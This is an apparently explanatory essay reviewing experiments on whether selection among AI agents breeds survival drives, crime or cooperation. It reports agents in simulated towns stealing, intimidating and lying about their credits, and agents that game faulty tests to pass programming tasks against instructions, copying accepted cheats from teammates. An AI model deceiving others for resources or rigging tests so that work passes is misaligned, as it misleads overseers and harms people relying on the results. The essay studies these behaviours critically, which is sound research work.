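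In another test, researchers told a single agent to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but in only 33% of trials when the route crossed a lethal poison zone. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. If survival drives simply grew with capability, these stronger models should have been the most reluctant. Refusing to cross isn't clear evidence of a survival drive, since an agent that expects to die on the way may reasonably doubt it can bring back the treasure.

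The agents could reproduce, and a population of GPT-4o-mini agents grew exponentially when food was plentiful. But all of them ran on the same model with the same basic instructions, so selection had no inherited differences in policy to act on. The world contained no people, and agents could harm only one another.

### Five simulated towns

In September 2026, Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* described AI agents going on crime sprees in a virtual world. Emergence AI, the company that built the platform behind the story, published its first account in May. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account.

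They ran five towns for 15 days, each with ten agents. The agents had to earn energy to stay alive, could pass laws by a 70% vote, and had instructions not to steal, attack others or commit arson. Only the underlying models differed between towns. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* gives the number of crimes in one representative run of each:

| Models in the town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
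|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| All four | 352 | 3 |

Crime doesn't predict survival in this table. One peaceful town and one violent town kept all their agents, and another of each lost all of theirs. The GPT-5-mini agents died within a week because they neglected the actions that would have kept them alive. If anything, these towns selected for basic competence at earning energy.

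Emergence AI drew attention to the mixed town, where Claude agents that had been peaceful among their own kind took up intimidation and theft. The later paper puts this in proportion. The two Claude agents committed three of the crimes it counted, in 8,168 actions, and one agent was responsible for all three. Company affected Grok far more, and for the better: crimes fell from 4.6% of its actions in its own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. (The paper attributes 237 crimes to agents in the mixed town, well below the company's earlier figure of 352.)

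Counting crimes also misses less obvious misconduct. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, its agents begged others for credits and claimed to have none, when the town's accounts showed that they had some.

According to Live Science, the researchers think the agents turned to crime because they had time to evolve distinct personalities. "Evolve" can only mean "change over time" here, because agents died but no town ever added a new one, so nothing passed to a next generation. The mixed town approved a newcomer called Lux and published a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared. The agents may also have had little time to change, since the towns diverged within the first week and the Grok town lasted only about four days.

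Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs showed the same broad pattern, but they make no statistical claims about the models. These were mostly cheaper versions rather than the companies' best. The victims of the crimes were other agents. The platform can also create shocks such as sudden scarcity or an infrastructure failure, so it would be useful for testing selection if its agents had successors.

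### Cheating that spreads by example

Behaviour can also spread among agents without any of them dying or multiplying. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a wrong test, which correct code always failed. The instructions told agents to report any task they couldn't complete and not to write code specially to pass a test. Most of the 17 experiments used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna.

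When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, let each agent see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Warnings from honest agents limited it to 12%. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem, so the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task.

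Imitation can count as inheritance in Lewontin's sense, and agents did copy accepted cheats more often than rejected ones. Selection also depends on whether the habit lasts, and it lasted within a conversation but mostly disappeared afterward. When agents moved on to a fresh problem in the same conversation, the cheating rate was 70% among those that had started with an accepted cheat in view and 32% among those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

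Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But which models resist cheating may depend on the set-up. Vaid mentions another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

The main weakness is that every task was impossible to pass honestly. Agents might behave differently if they could choose between an easy cheat and a harder honest solution. No real users received the code, but cheating would harm anyone who relied on software that had passed its tests this way.

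### Programs that evolve against their rivals

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that competition selects for capability. The researchers used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs share a computer's memory and are written to crash one another. GPT-4.1 mini wrote altered copies of existing programs, and the copies that fought best became the parents of later ones. The experiment therefore had real inheritance and differential copying, although the researchers set the rules for both.

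The researchers first evolved programs to beat a single, fixed opponent written by a person. This produced narrow specialists, each of which could beat or draw with an average of only 28% of 294 human-written programs.

They then added opponents over time, so that the new program in each round had to defeat the winners of earlier rounds. Across 96 separate runs, later winners did better against human-written programs they had not faced before, and one of the best beat or drew with 85% of them. Winners from different runs also came to behave more alike, though their code remained just as varied. This convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs.

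The result supports the idea that an opponent who keeps changing selects for general ability rather than the fixed answer that a fixed problem favors. Part of the improvement may instead come from more search, because each round built on earlier winners. Giving programs the same amount of search against one unchanging opponent would separate the two effects.

The experiment is weaker evidence about goals. The most successful programs tended to run many copies of a process at once, so an enemy had to stop every copy. This made them resilient, but it doesn't require foresight. The language model that wrote the programs was not itself under selection, and the programs couldn't harm anyone outside the game.

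### When cooperation spreads

Selection can also favour cooperation among AI agents. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), four recent models wrote strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. For each of three prompt styles, every model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, giving 12 sets of 75.

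A simulation then started with four agents of each type. It repeatedly replaced one agent with a copy of another, favouring agents that scored well, until only one type remained. Cooperative agents won most often in 10 of the 12 sets. Aggressive agents won between 2% and 27% of runs, depending on the set, which is below the third that each type would win by chance.

When aggressive agents started with eight of the 12 places and a tenth of all moves went wrong at random, they won an average of about 65% of runs. Chance alone would have given them 67%, so selection no longer worked against them but did not clearly favour them either.

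Earlier results were more mixed. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the better-scoring half of the agents survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell among those running on GPT-4o. The experiment had no control in which survivors were chosen at random, so the changes might have come from how each model rewrites advice rather than from selection.

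Which agents succeed also depends on the game. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) started with equal numbers of cooperative, deceptive and plain payoff-maximising agents, all running on the model Kimi-K2, and let the higher-scoring types become more common. Cooperative agents did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but plain payoff-maximisers took over in a coin-collecting game, where a cooperative strategy is harder to write as a program. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects that the outcomes of such experiments follow largely from payoffs the experimenter has chosen. In Zúñiga Bolívar's tournament, for example, each pair played 1,000 rounds, which gives a betrayed player plenty of time to retaliate.

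Both of these later experiments copy some types of agent more than others, and the copies inherit their type, but the types never change and no new ones appear. The cooperation is also only among AI agents, so the experiments can't show whether Hendrycks is right to expect AI systems to cooperate with one another and leave people out.

### What a decisive experiment would need

Nobody has yet run an experiment that combines inherited policies, shared shocks, rivals and a measure of what agents sacrifice to benefit people. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to build from existing parts. Agents could inherit their instructions with small changes, as in the market run by Pilgrim and colleagues, and earn the computing power they need to copy themselves. Some of the changes should affect planning, backups and the treatment of people, so that selection can act on those traits.

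Shocks should hit all agents at once, with a known probability, and they should be frequent. In a market with 25 rounds and a 2% chance of a shock in each, 60% of runs would have no shock. With a 10% chance and 200 rounds, each run would have about 20. Comparing this with a version in which agents fail separately at the same rate would show whether it matters that the harm is shared.

Helping people has to use up something the researchers can measure. Agents might spend part of their earnings on keeping a water supply clean for a town that isn't their customer, or they might be able to take small sums of real money from volunteers who have agreed to the risk. Before selection begins, the researchers could run the same agents with and without this service to measure how much it slows their growth. The population would need to be large, because luck outweighs any disadvantage much smaller than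 one divided by the number of agents. With 20 agents that threshold is 5%, so detecting a 1% disadvantage would take several hundred agents.

Several versions would then separate the possible causes:

- In one, agents survive at random, which shows how far the model that rewrites the instructions changes them by itself. A model trained to be kind might keep editing ruthlessness out.
- In another, shocks occur but agents don't compete for computing power.
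- In a third, agents compete but no shocks occur.
- In a fourth, both pressures apply, and people restore helpful agents first after a shock.

For the last version, Lo and Zhao's model predicts that about half of a lineage's copies will end up helping if people restore only the helpful ones, and that none will if people restore every agent equally. This assumes that shocks come in 10% of rounds, helping takes a fifth of an agent's resources, and agents can't recover by themselves.

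The researchers would then need to test the survivors in conditions new to them. If the survivors had learned to prepare for a shock when a warning light came on, the researchers could disconnect the light and provide a different sign of trouble. Agents that plan might notice the new sign, but agents with a fixed habit would be unprepared. The researchers could also make harming the town profitable for the first time. Survivors that had only lacked a reason to harm it would probably start, while those that gave its interests some weight would hold back, at least while the profit was small.
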